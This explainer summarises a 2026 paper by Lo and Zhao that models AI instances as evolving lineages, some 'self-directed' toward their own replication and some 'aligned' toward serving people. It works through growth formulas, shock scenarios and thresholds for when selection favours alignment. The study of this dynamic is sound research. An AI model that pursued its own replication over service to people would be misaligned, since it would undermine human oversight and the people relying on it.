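*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models how AI and human populations affect each other. The individuals in its AI population are *AI instances*, rather than conversations or served copies. An AI instance is a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard model, so a served copy of a larger model counts as several instances. If a copy of model A needed twice as much compute as a copy of model B, 100 copies of each would make A two-thirds of the population.

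Instances that share a heritable policy form a lineage, such as a family of models. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which takes three months to a year. In each cycle, an instance is either *self-directed*, spending all its resources on its own replication, or *aligned*, spending a fraction c of them on a service to people, such as maintaining public infrastructure. The lineage's type, f, is the probability that one of its instances is aligned in a given cycle.

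Each cycle also has a probability p of a shock that hits every instance in the lineage, such as a failure of their shared weights or a cut in the energy supply. The lineage can restore some instances by itself, and people may restore others. Lo and Zhao call human restoration perfectly targeted if people restore only aligned instances. They also allow people to reward aligned instances in normal cycles, but this calculation omits those rewards.

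In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, shocks have a probability of 0.05, alignment uses 0.10 of an instance's resources, and targeting is perfect. A self-directed instance leaves two offspring in a normal cycle, and human restoration adds one offspring after a shock. If the lineage's own restoration adds 0.3 of an offspring, the offspring per instance are as follows.

| Action | Normal cycle (95%) | Shock (5%) | Average |
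|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1.915 |
| Aligned | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.775 |

On average the self-directed instance leaves more offspring. But a population multiplies from one cycle to the next, so one very bad cycle reduces everything that comes after it. Long-run growth therefore depends on the average of the logarithm of the growth factor, where the growth factor is the number of instances at the end of a cycle divided by the number at the start. With perfect targeting and no rewards in normal cycles, Lo and Zhao's formula for a lineage of type f becomes

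growth rate = p × log(a + f × h) + (1 − p) × log(m × (1 − c × f)).

Here a is the lineage's own restoration, h is human restoration and m is the number of offspring a self-directed instance leaves in a normal cycle. The first part rises with f because people restore aligned instances after a shock. The second part falls with f because alignment costs something in every normal cycle. The growth rate is highest when

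f = p/c − (1 − p) × a/h = 0.5 − 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.215.

Selection therefore favours a lineage whose instances take the aligned action about 21% of the time. Over 20 cycles with one shock, a single instance of a wholly self-directed lineage grows to about 157,000 instances (2^19 × 0.3), a wholly aligned one to about 92,000 (1.8^19 × 1.3), and the mixed one to about 179,000. In each normal cycle, the mixed lineage produces about 2% fewer offspring per instance than the self-directed one, but in the shock it produces 0.515 per instance, compared with 0.3 for the self-directed lineage.

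So adding up the members' separate prospects gives the wrong answer here. In any one cycle, a self-directed instance has more expected offspring than an aligned one, but a lineage with some aligned instances outgrows one with none. The advantage comes from spreading a shared risk, which a single instance can't do. Doolittle's clone of cells with varied temperature preferences has the same kind of advantage.

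The advantage is also small. With these numbers, the mixed lineage grows about 0.6% faster per cycle than the self-directed one, so the ratio of their sizes would take about 109 cycles to double, or 27 years at three months a cycle.

### Instances that act independently or as one

The mixed lineage's success depends on its instances choosing independently, so that in every cycle about a fifth of them are aligned. Lo and Zhao also consider the opposite extreme, in which all the instances in a lineage take the same action in each cycle, and f is the probability that the whole lineage takes the aligned one. Their Proposition D.1 shows that the growth rate is then

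f × (growth rate if always aligned) + (1 − f) × (growth rate if always self-directed).

This is a weighted average, so it can't be higher than the larger of its two numbers. Mixing no longer helps, because in any given cycle the lineage has either all of its instances aligned or none. If a shock arrives in a self-directed cycle, people have no aligned instances to restore. Selection favours whichever pure type grows faster, and with the numbers above that is the self-directed type, by 157,000 instances to 92,000. The favoured share of aligned behaviour falls from about 21% to zero, although the costs, the shocks and the human response are unchanged.

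Acting as one doesn't always work against alignment. Without rewards in normal cycles and with perfect targeting, Lo and Zhao's condition for full alignment is that the lineage's own restoration, as a fraction of human restoration, is at most

1 ÷ ((1 − c)^(−(1 − p)/p) − 1),

which comes to about 0.156 here. Below that level, a lineage that acts as one evolves to be completely aligned. Independent instances evolve to be partly aligned as long as the fraction is below 0.526.

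| Own restoration as a fraction of human restoration | Aligned share if instances act independently | Aligned share if instances act as one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 40.5% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 21.5% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% |

Lo and Zhao treat independence as most natural when instances are separately deployed copies, and as only an approximation when one large served copy contains several instances. Served copies of one model can act differently because they answer different requests. But an operator can also change one instruction for the whole fleet, and every copy may then change its behaviour on the same day. A real lineage probably lies somewhere between fully independent copies and copies that all change together, and it could move towards either when an operator changes how it runs its service.

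It is also unclear whether people reward instances or lineages. Lo and Zhao assume that people decide separately for each instance whether to restore it, but the operators in the previous section mostly restored or withdrew whole models. If people restored a lineage in proportion to its share of aligned instances, and spread the restoration evenly over all its instances, the average number of offspring after a shock would still be a + f × h, and the growth formula would stay the same. So we can't use the formula to tell whether people are responding to the instance or to the lineage, just as we couldn't use the regression to tell whether copies belong to conversations or to fleets. If people instead restored a lineage only when its record passed some threshold, the formula would no longer hold.

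Lo and Zhao call their thresholds theoretical conditions, not forecasts, mainly because nobody has good data on how often shared failures wipe out a lineage's instances. They drew 400,000 random combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration, assuming independent instances, no self-restoration and no rewards in normal cycles. Selection favoured some alignment in only 7.9% of the combinations. The share rose to 48.5% when they assumed people were much better at directing restoration to aligned instances, so in their model the accuracy of human judgement can matter as much as the choice of unit.
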